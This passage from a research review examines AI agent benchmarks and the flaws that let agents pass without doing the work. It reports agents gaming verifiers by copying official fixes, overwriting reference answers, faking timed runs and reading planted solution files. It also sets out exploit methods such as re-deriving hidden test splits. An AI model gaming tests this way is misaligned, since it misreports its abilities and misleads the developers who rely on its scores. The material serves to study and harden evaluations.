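BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how many tasks are affected.

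These results look much worse than those from the earlier attacks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which succeeded on 15% to 53% of its tasks. Those attackers couldn't see the verifier's code, whereas BenchJack can, and it attacks the grading system that all the tasks share.

Some of the same researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, had attacked eight benchmarks in the spring. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports scores of about 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. BenchJack's later exploit passed all 369 OSWorld tasks, so the 73% reflected the limits of the earlier attack.

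MLE-bench uses old data-science competitions and hides part of the data for grading. One of BenchJack's exploits downloads the original data and repeats the split with the same random seed, which recovers the hidden answers in 74 of 75 competitions. This seems to conflict with BenchJack's own rule against downloading files in order to cheat. The exploit would fail if the agent had no internet access.

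Published scores do sometimes come from cheating, though the exploits themselves don't show this. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' version histories.

They then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. Almost every patch stopped the exploit it was written for, but BenchJack found new exploits when they ran it again on the patched versions. The share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% in all four, and BenchJack could no longer hack any task in WebArena or OSWorld.

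SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first patch. Wang, Li and colleagues blame the benchmarks' design, which lets the agent interfere with the system that grades it, and argue that patching the code can't create the missing separation between the two. Hao Wang, who led the work, told Buntz that traditional software development had an explicit stage for system design, which many agent benchmarks skip.

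### Hardening a verifier without rejecting good work

A repaired verifier has to be tested on honest work as well as on hacks, because a verifier that rejected everything would have no hackable tasks. Zeng and colleagues did this in October 2026, when they studied whether a weaker model, given enough attempts, can repair a verifier well enough to resist hacking by stronger models. They call the method weak-to-strong verifier hardening.

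Their system first separates the agent from the verifier. It runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment and uses the files that change to list those the verifier needs. After that, it passes only the listed files to the verifier, which runs in a fresh system that the agent can't touch.

A loop of attack and repair follows, for up to 15 rounds. One agent, the hacker, reads the verifier's code and gets three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second agent, the fixer, changes the verifier or the list of files. The system accepts the repair only if it gets through three checks:

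- A reviewer confirms that the repair hasn't removed real tests or changed the task.
- All stored correct solutions still pass.
- A new agent, which sees only the original instructions, can still solve the task.

The last check caught a mistake in the repair of a task to write an image classifier. The repair had shortened the list of files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. But the new agent's solution needed a file that was no longer on the list, so the system rejected the repair and the fixer put the file back.

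The hacker and fixer used GPT-5.6 Luna, and Zeng and colleagues tested the results with three stronger models. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, as a percentage of attempts:

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks, no help | Successful attacks, given known exploits | Successful attacks, given the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
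| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| After separation | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After hardening | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Attacks became much rarer, and the pass rate for honest attempts fell by about two percentage points (roughly six of 306 attempts). Without the three checks on repairs, the honest pass rate fell to 71.2%, so an unchecked fixer would have caused about a fifth of honest attempts to fail.

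Honest passes fell more on SETA, a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These drops are only a rough measure of how often the hardened verifiers reject correct work. Zeng and colleagues counted every pass by an agent they had asked to work honestly, without checking whether the solution was correct, so some of the lost passes may have been wrong answers that the stricter verifiers caught.

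The method is cheap, at an estimated $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $1.65 per SETA task, although these figures exclude some model calls. Luna could already solve the 102 tasks, so the results may not carry over to harder ones.

### Screening before training, auditing during it

Xiaomi combined several of these checks when it trained MiMo-V2.6. In early experiments, its agents often looked up published fixes instead of working them out. One agent, which had to repair the testing tool pytest, installed a newer version and read the corrected code. Xiaomi therefore removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and later entries in the version history, and blocked access to outside sources of the fixes.

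Xiaomi then ran a hack agent, which had the tricks from the early experiments and searched for new ones. The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training and had missed in its clean-up. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, and Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment.

During training, Xiaomi regularly searched the records of the agents' work and used what it found to repair the environments. For many coding tasks, a grading agent also compared attempts at the same task and set an attempt's reward to zero when it confirmed that the attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both the larger and smaller models.

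It is hard to tell how much of this low rate is due to the screening, because Xiaomi had also trained the model beforehand on examples of recognising and correcting its own cheating, and it reports no comparison run without the safeguards. The rate also excludes hacks that the grader failed to confirm. With about 25,000 attempts in each training step, even a 1% rate would mean about 250 hacks per step. But the grader cancelled the reward for confirmed hacks, so the model had less to learn from them.

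### Does patching remove only known exploits?

One possible objection is that all these repairs fix only known exploits and leave the rest for a better attacker. BenchJack's second round of attacks supports this, as does General Reasoning's experience with Avalon-M1, whose agents found new loopholes after researchers closed old ones.

In one task from Zeng and colleagues, for example, the agent has to write a program that quickly averages a large table of numbers on a graphics chip. The hacker first overwrote the saved reference answers with zeros and submitted zeros. After the first repair, it copied the saved answers, and after the second, it altered the reference program. After the third, it returned correct results when the verifier checked correctness, but returned zeros to save time when the verifier measured speed. Once the verifier checked the timed runs too, the hacker computed the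 answer once and reused it, because every run had the same input. The fifth repair gave each run a new input.

The hacker then failed three times, and the loop stopped. Opus 5 still evaded the timer, which measured only the graphics chip, by doing the calculation on the computer's ordinary processor.

Opus 5's results on Terminal-Bench also partly support the sceptic. After hardening, only 5.2% of attacks based on known exploits succeeded, but 63.1% succeeded when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code. With three attempts per task, it could still hack 71.6% of tasks.

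But some repairs in the same experiment did more than block a known exploit. Moving the verifier to a separate system cut the success rate of attacks based on known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%, before the loop had found any exploits and without using the list of known ones. The later repairs also worked against attacks that Opus 5 devised itself. Across the three sets of tasks, Opus 5 could initially hack 295 without help, but after hardening it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%).

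Repeated search also did better than collecting exploits and patching once. Zeng and colleagues gathered up to 15 successful attacks per task and made a single repair, which had to pass the same kinds of checks. When given the verifier's code, Opus 5 succeeded in 83.3% of attacks after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The loop cost about six times as much, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. Later rounds also helped less. The first two cut the success rate from 96.1% to 76.8%, and the next thirteen lowered it to 63.1%.

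The objection therefore mostly holds for patches to individual tests, but it is much weaker against changes that limit what an agent can access. How much the remaining exploits matter depends on the attacker. A model in training doesn't normally see the verifier's code, but it gets far more than three attempts.

### Planting hacks on purpose

A search for exploits can miss some, so another approach is to add known ones and record which agents use them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi inside a simulated file system. In some games, the files include the answer or the game's source code with a deliberate bug, such as a Tower of Hanoi rule check that lets a player put a large disk on a small one. In two-player games, an agent can read its opponent's instructions or insert messages into what the opponent sees.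 The software flags each of these actions automatically, so nobody has to judge whether the agent cheated.

The experiment tested 12 models on 21 games, with three games in a row per trial. On average, models used a planted hack in 17.2% of trials, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited bugs most often (34.8%), followed by reading the opponent's instructions (17.5%), reading the answer (12.7%) and interfering with the opponent (3.8%). In a separate experiment with ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

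*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the idea to 89 command-line tasks. It puts each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and records every access to them. Each model attempted the tasks with no warning and with each of four warnings. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Warning about an information leak | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin" |
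|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. The first warning is the most realistic, because a developer who knew about a leak would remove it. This warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models and raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

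The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni say a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The system counts this as a hack whether or not the model discloses it. The system also misses any hack that doesn't involve the planted files, so it gives a lower bound on how often agents exploit the environment in any way.

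There is little evidence so far that planted hacks predict natural ones. In the text games, how often a model used one kind of hack did not reliably predict how often it used another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of trials but read the planted answer in 10%. GPT-5.4 never read the planted answer but exploited the bugs in 28% of trials.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their models on two other cheating benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78 to 100% of its tasks. In EvilGenie, which uses programming problems, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. With only four models and rates so close to 0 or 100%, such rankings could easily change.

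Neither study compares planted hacks with the hacks that the same models find in unmodified tasks, which would be the direct test. For now, planted hacks measure only whether a model exploits a particular kind of planted opportunity and whether a warning helps prevent it.

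## Are popular benchmarks better checked than new ones?

People often notice serious faults in a popular benchmark, but the faults may still be there, and wide use brings problems that a new benchmark doesn't have. Few researchers run all these checks on an environment they didn't build. It is easier to choose one that hundreds of others have used and assume that somebody would have noticed any serious fault.

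### The case for established environments

Patterson and colleagues argue that designing environments is hard and that most people who develop algorithms have little practice at it. Over years or even decades, researchers have adjusted the few environments that lasted, and they know what good performance on them looks like, which they don't know for a new environment. In Mountain Car, for example, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the older algorithm SARSA(λ) can find a good policy in about a dozen episodes. If a new algorithm needs a thousand, its developer has reason to suspect a fault in it.

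New environments also tend to suit the algorithm their designers are working on. Suppose DQN does badly at swinging up a pendulum. Its developers might add a time limit and random starting positions to make learning easier, and keep adjusting the task until DQN does well. If they then compare DQN with a different kind of algorithm on the adjusted task, DQN has an unintended advantage. Patterson and colleagues make an exception for small diagnostic environments, which researchers build to expose one problem.

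Castro wants benchmarks to be well understood, diverse, free of experimenter bias and easy to extend, and argues that Atari still does well on these criteria. Most reviewers know the games, so they can judge a result. The roughly 60 games differ in difficulty and in how often they give rewards. Professional designers made them for people to enjoy, so no researcher shaped them to suit an algorithm. Others have since added continuous joystick control, partly hidden screens and multiplayer games, which lets researchers study new questions without building a new benchmark.

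Independent design removes one kind of bias but doesn't guarantee a correct reward. Castro hopes it will help avoid faulty rewards and cites OpenAI's account of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. But CoastRunners was also made for human players, and Atari's designers left their games predictable enough for an agent to play without seeing the screen. Patterson and colleagues warn readers not to assume that a published environment is correct or sensible.

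### How Mountain Car changed

Mountain Car's history supports both the argument and the warning. According to Patterson and colleagues, Andrew Moore introduced the task in a 1990 doctoral thesis as Puck on a Hill, with continuous actions and a reward for reaching the goal. Years later, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, shaped the hill as a cosine wave, made the actions discrete and changed the reward to −1 per step. Their version was the standard for over 20 years. In 2016, OpenAI's Gym added a cutoff after 200 steps to improve the performance of neural-network agents.

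The cutoff gives the same score, −200, to every policy that fails to leave the valley within 200 steps, including one that would never get out. Without the cutoff, a policy that takes 300 steps would earn −300, and one that takes 1,000 steps would earn −1,000. The cutoff also makes the time-limit error possible.

The change also makes a weakness of DQN harder to see, because it makes Mountain Car easier for neural networks. DQN learns slowly and unstably on the task and settles on a worse policy than SARSA(λ). Patterson and colleagues think this makes the task worth running, because it shows where DQN could improve.

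### SWE-bench and its audits

SWE-bench is among the most used and most audited agent benchmarks. The original version, released in 2023, consists of bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the fix that the project accepted and the tests that came with that fix. An agent sees the bug report and the code, and has to write a patch that passes the tests without seeing them.

The projects' programmers had written these tests to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's. In one task, the bug report said that a function ignored one of its settings. The tests required a warning with the exact wording the programmers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

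In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), this removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of those that remained became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Verified has fewer hard tasks, which explains part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if many of the dropped tasks had been impossible. Epoch AI judged that Verified had a relatively low error rate.

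In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct solutions. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the description covers only one.

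The 59.4% covers only the audited tasks. Good models keep failing tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, so such tasks are likely to be overrepresented in this sample. The rate for all of Verified is at least about 16%, which assumes that the other 362 tasks have no such flaws. The audit also probably missed many tasks whose tests accept wrong patches, because such tests make a task easier to pass and OpenAI didn't review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

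### From SWE-bench Pro to version 2

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. The benchmark's public part had 731 tasks from 11 projects, and people had added detailed requirements to the original bug reports. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes one such rise at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over a weekend in the spring of 2026, the score of a model in training jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't risen in the same way, so the team suspected a hack. The system images for the tasks still contained each project's later version history, and the agent had searched this history for the official fix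 and read it.

A user had reported this flaw on SWE-bench Pro's public issue page the year before. Adams and colleagues also found it in the related benchmark Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds the images for another, SWE-PolyBench. After the researchers removed the later history, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub, in web archives and in published software packages.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and in another, software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, tests that let incomplete work pass, instructions that left out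 requirements, and instructions that were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from version histories.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision that followed in October. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. When they corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix had to solve it from the new text. The revision repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, which left 642.

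These 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. In 223 of the tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files. Many of these changes just stopped the grader from running a whole project's tests when it needed only a few.

Dan and colleagues also found that a leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

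The best system scores 99.4% on the repaired tasks, so some of Pro's apparent difficulty came from its faults. One task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac. Its tests expected "Sample" where a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app", and no system that Dan and colleagues tried could pass it. All five systems they compared on the task solved it once the instructions said to leave out the suffix. They conclude that small score differences between the top systems no longer reflect differences in ability, but still find the benchmark useful for weaker models and for comparing costs.

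The repairs were much less effective at fixing weak tests than at fixing the other kind of error. Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 repaired tasks and got wrong patches past the tests in 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but only looked them up in a table of the 16 that the tests used. The engineers almost never wrote new tests, so they usually had to drop tasks whose tests were too weak, and they dropped 33 for this reason. If Rajan's sample is typical, a wrong patch can still pass the tests in about 150 of the 642 tasks.

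### Well-tested parts and ageing tasks

A benchmark assembled from well-tested parts can also lose the benefit of that testing. Medallists from international programming contests built LiveCodeBench Pro and criticised the weak tests of its predecessor, LiveCodeBench. Many of LiveCodeBench Pro's problems come from Codeforces, a contest site where expert testers write inputs to catch faulty solutions. Contestants can also submit inputs that break solutions that had passed, and the site adds every successful input to its tests.

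But the test cases in LiveCodeBench Pro's public set differ from the Codeforces ones, and some wrong solutions pass them. The official leaderboard may use the Codeforces tests. Model developers who run the benchmark themselves probably use the public set, so their scores don't benefit from the checking done on the Codeforces tests. Atari has a similar weakness, because the games are well tested but researchers disagree about which settings to use with them.

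Other faults appear only after release. Human reviewers spent an average of three hours on each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, and the developers had an agent try to cheat on it, but *Benchmarks as Software* reports that 28 of the 89 tasks later needed repair. In 12 of these, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release, so no earlier review could have caught the problem. A benchmark that depends on outside software will get worse with age unless somebody maintains it, even if many people use it.

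### What popularity does to a benchmark

When a benchmark is popular, more people find errors in it. Within months of its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. Earlier audits and public reports had identified half of the 28 tasks that needed repair. This is the strongest argument for established benchmarks, but the reports help only if somebody acts on them. The leak in SWE-bench Pro was publicly known months before Poolside's model exploited it.

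Popularity also leads to overfitting and leaked answers. SWE-bench's bug reports and fixes are public, and models train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each model reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced one task's description and the line numbers of its fix when given only the task's ID.

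Leaked answers can help a model get past faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting, "edit_only", that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A model without this memory could write a good patch and still fail, so a higher score on such tasks may only mean that a model has seen more of the answers.

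Agents that start with no knowledge can't have memorized the answers, but researchers can still fit their methods to a benchmark. Patterson and colleagues write that once algorithms do passably on a hard environment, reviewers begin to demand improvements on it, and researchers then tune their methods for ever smaller gains. Early Atari researchers tuned their methods on five games and tested them on others, but Castro reports that this separation has become less common.

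Focusing on a few popular games can mislead a whole line of research. Many researchers studying exploration concentrated on Atari games where rewards are hard to find, and developed methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. A 2020 study by Taïga and colleagues, cited by Patterson and colleagues, found that simpler methods based on occasional random actions did better across the full set of games.

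A third effect is that errors become harder to fix as a benchmark becomes popular, because correcting them makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. For this reason, Patterson and colleagues advise caution about changing an environment. By their argument, the known results that make an old environment useful are also a reason to leave its mistakes uncorrected.

*Benchmarks as Software* compares 19 agents before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places, although the overall order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958). Such repairs probably wouldn't overturn a claim that one agent is far ahead of another, but they might overturn one based on a narrow lead.

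Revising a benchmark also creates work for people who have built on it. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes 85 tasks for teams of agents, built from 80 SWE-bench Pro tasks before the revision. The researchers later checked all 80 and found that nine were no longer in the new version. For 68 of the other 71, the old official fix had the same result on the old and new tests.

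These drawbacks give maintainers a reason to leave errors alone, but they don't show how often maintainers do so. Giving a corrected benchmark a new version number reduces the problem, because old scores can still be interpreted if papers state the version. Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and Gymnasium all use version numbers. Meta-World labelled a change to its rewards poorly, which caused confusion.

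### Why the known error rates can't settle it

Popular benchmarks also look worse than they should next to little-used ones, because people have examined them more closely. If 20% of a popular benchmark's tasks are faulty and users have found four-fifths of those, its known error rate is 16%. If 40% of a little-used benchmark's tasks are faulty and users have found a tenth of those, its known error rate is only 4%, so it looks more reliable despite having twice the share of faulty tasks.

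The tools for finding errors have also improved. OpenAI notes that better models make it practical to inspect tests and attempted solutions much more closely. In the same sample of Verified, Rajan's stronger attacker found more than twice as many hackable tasks as the weaker one. An unchanged benchmark that passed an audit in 2024 may therefore fail one in 2026.

To settle the question, auditors would have to check random samples of tasks from popular and little-used benchmarks of the same kind and age. They would need to use the same attacker, number of attempts and standard of proof for every task, preferably without knowing which benchmark it came from. They should look for both wrong work that passes and correct work that fails. An audit of tasks that models often fail, like OpenAI's for Verified, would mostly find correct work that fails.

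Rajan comes closest to this, having used one attacking model on four benchmarks released in 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks that accepted wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

The benchmark with the highest rate is the successor to a very popular one and had just been through 404 hours of expert review. The gap between it and DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, is too large to be due to chance. So popularity and repair don't guarantee a low rate of this kind of error. But four benchmarks are too few to show a general trend, and Terminal-Bench 4.1, which did well, also belongs to a popular series. Rajan's attacks don't measure how often the tests reject correct work, the error that SWE-bench Pro V2's engineers worked hardest to remove.

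An easier first step would be to compare the error rates from the audit in which one language model checked 168 benchmarks with each benchmark's age and the number of papers that use it. The model makes mistakes, but the audit would at least have covered little-used benchmarks as well as famous ones.

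## Do worst-case problems resemble the ones researchers care about?

Theorists often define an MDP in a few lines of mathematics. This avoids many of the faults of popular benchmarks, because there is no emulator to configure and there are no published answers for a model to memorise. Many of these MDPs are worst-case problems, designed to be as hard as possible for any algorithm. Most benchmark problems that researchers have fully analysed are far easier, so an algorithm's results on worst-case MDPs are a poor predictor of its results on those benchmarks. Worst-case MDPs are still useful for proving guarantees and exposing particular weaknesses.

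### What a lower bound proves

A lower bound means that, for any algorithm, there is some MDP in a given class on which it needs at least a certain number of steps to find a good policy. An upper bound means that one particular algorithm never needs more than a certain number of steps on any MDP in the class. When the two bounds are close, no other algorithm can have a much better guarantee for that class.

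Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove a lower bound with a very simple construction. Suppose that an episode lasts 20 steps and offers 4 actions at each step. One sequence of 20 actions earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences. A failed attempt rules out one of them and gives no hint about the rest, so an algorithm has to try about half of them to have an even chance of success. That takes about 11 trillion steps, or four months at a million steps per second. For A actions and T steps, the bound is

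steps needed ≥ T × (Aᵀ/2 − 1), with Aᵀ/2 rounded up

Trying the sequences in random order needs almost exactly this many steps, so no algorithm can do much better than blind search.

Despite the bound, an algorithm can be fast on some of these MDPs. For example, an algorithm that always starts by going up 20 times will immediately solve the MDP that rewards this sequence, but it will be slow on most of the others.

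The five by five gridworld also has 4 actions, but it is much easier because many routes lead to the same cell, and what the agent learns about a cell applies whichever route it took. In the hidden-sequence problem, every sequence leads to a different state, so there are more than a trillion states. The R-MAX algorithm treats each untried action as if it gave the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it. In a deterministic MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of T steps, R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps. For the gridworld with 20-step episodes, that is 2,000 steps.

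### One good choice among 640

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, construct a hard problem with far fewer states. The agent starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then moves through a branching tree and takes one last action at the end of a branch. That action leads to a good state or a bad state, where the agent stays until the episode ends. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of departure time, branch and last action makes the good state slightly more likely. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step from a fixed time onwards, so the agent loses no reward by waiting.

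With 24 states, 4 actions and 30-step episodes, for example, the agent can choose from 10 departure times, 16 branches and 4 last actions, which makes 640 combinations. If we want a policy whose return is within 0.3 of the best, the proof uses a version in which the special combination leads to the good state about 53.5% of the time and has an average return of 9.1. The other 639 all average 8.5, so getting two of the three choices right earns no more than getting none right. The agent has to try each combination many times to notice the difference.

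The bound applies to any algorithm that is guaranteed to find a policy within ε of the best with a probability of at least 1 − δ. On some MDP of this kind, it needs on average at least

(1/3456) × (T³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ)

episodes. For the example above, with δ = 0.05, this is about 25,000. Theorists care mainly about how the number grows. Halving ε quadruples it, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by eight. An existing algorithm called BPI-UCBVI has an upper bound that grows in the same way, so there is little room for a better worst-case guarantee.

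### What 155 benchmark problems look like

To compare the difficulty of real benchmarks with that of worst-case problems, researchers need a complete list of each benchmark's states, which nobody has for most video games. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan wrote a program that tries every action in every state it can reach, and used it to compute complete tables for 155 deterministic MDPs, some with tens of millions of states. Of these, 67 come from Atari, 55 from Procgen (a set of video games with automatically generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (gridworlds with features such as keys and doors). The tables let them calculate the best possible return exactly and check whether PPO reached it within 5 million steps.

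They also calculated how good each action is if the agent behaves at random afterwards. An agent acts greedily on these values if it always picks the action with the highest value. This strategy works perfectly in the five by five gridworld, because an agent that wanders at random tends to reach the goal sooner from a closer cell, so the greedy choice always leads towards the goal.

In 104 of the 155 MDPs (67%), acting greedily on the random policy's values was already optimal. The table shows how this relates to PPO's success.

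| Is acting greedily on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the MDPs with this property and 29% of those without it. Predicting that PPO succeeds only when an MDP has the property would be right in 116 cases (75%), compared with 95 (61%) for always predicting success.

The property alone doesn't make a problem easy, because the hidden-sequence problem has it too. In that problem, the correct first action has about a one in 275 billion chance of leading to the reward and the other three have none, so the greedy choice is right. But an agent would need an enormous number of attempts to tell that chance from zero.

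### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their observation into an algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. At the first step of an episode, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions m times, each time following the sequence with random actions until the episode ends. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and repeats the process at each later step.

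Looking more than one action ahead helps when an early reward would distract the agent from a larger one. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.75 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another leads to a reward of 1 if the agent follows it with the right one of four actions. Under random play, the second option averages only 0.25, so GORP takes the 0.75 if it looks one action ahead (k = 1). If k = 2, it tries the right pair of actions and finds the reward of 1.

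GORP takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total. The effective horizon H combines k and m into one number:

H = k + log_A(m)

Here k and m are the settings that need the fewest total steps while giving GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. That total is T² × Aᴴ. If a problem has 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, and these settings are k = 1 and m = 16, the effective horizon H is 3 and the total is 25,600 steps. In the hidden-sequence problem, the effective horizon is roughly as long as the episode, and GORP is no better than blind search. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, the effective horizon is short and hardly grows with the length of the episode, even if the agent receives all those rewards at the end.

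For the first 50 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, with 3 actions available at each, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives an estimate of about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective-horizon estimate is more than a hundred times too high, but the worst-case bound is about 10¹⁹ times too high.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four other bounds: the worst-case bound, R-MAX's bound of S × A × T, and bounds based on the covering length and the planning window. The covering length measures how long random play takes to try every action in every state. The planning window is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. The table gives the results for PPO.

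| Bound | Rank correlation with PPO's training time | Median error (factor) | Correct predictions of success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63 |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72 |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75 |
| S × A × T | 0.26 | 20 | 67 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86 |

The first two columns cover only the MDPs that PPO solved, and the last uses the cut-off that worked best for each bound in hindsight. The worst-case bound does barely better than always predicting success. The S × A × T bound has the smallest error but ranks the problems badly, probably because PPO explores at random and doesn't need to visit every state. The effective horizon ranks them about as well as DQN's actual training times do (0.77).

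There is weaker evidence that the effective horizon predicts the effect of adding shaping rewards. In MiniGrid, the correlation between the change it predicted and the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70). The worst-case bound can't predict any change, because it doesn't depend on the rewards.

### Shortened games and random outcomes

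These 155 MDPs are simplified versions of the benchmarks. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, most of the Atari games allow only two decisions per second, and an Atari episode ends when the player loses a life. The collection excludes the largest problems, those with more than 100 million states. Some games appear several times with different episode lengths, so the collection contains fewer than 155 independent problems. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the effective horizon on the same collection that gave them the idea for it. In full-length versions of seven Atari games, though, GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two games and better than one of them in another three.

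These games were deterministic too, so GORP could memorise a sequence of actions, as the Brute did. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests the 155 MDPs with sticky actions added. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still came within 5% of the best return, as a share of the range between the lowest and best possible returns. GORP solved only 26 of the 155. A new version called SQIRL, which uses a neural network to estimate values for states it hasn't seen, solved 69, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO.

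SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues tuned SQIRL's settings separately for each environment, so these counts don't fairly rank the algorithms. But the results suggest that many of these games need only random exploration and a little lookahead, even when outcomes are partly random.

Benchmarks may also be easy because of how researchers choose them. Patterson and colleagues warn that designers can keep adjusting a new environment until their algorithm does well on it. An environment on which no algorithm makes progress is also unlikely to become popular. The 155 MDPs may therefore be easier than the problems researchers want to solve but can't yet.

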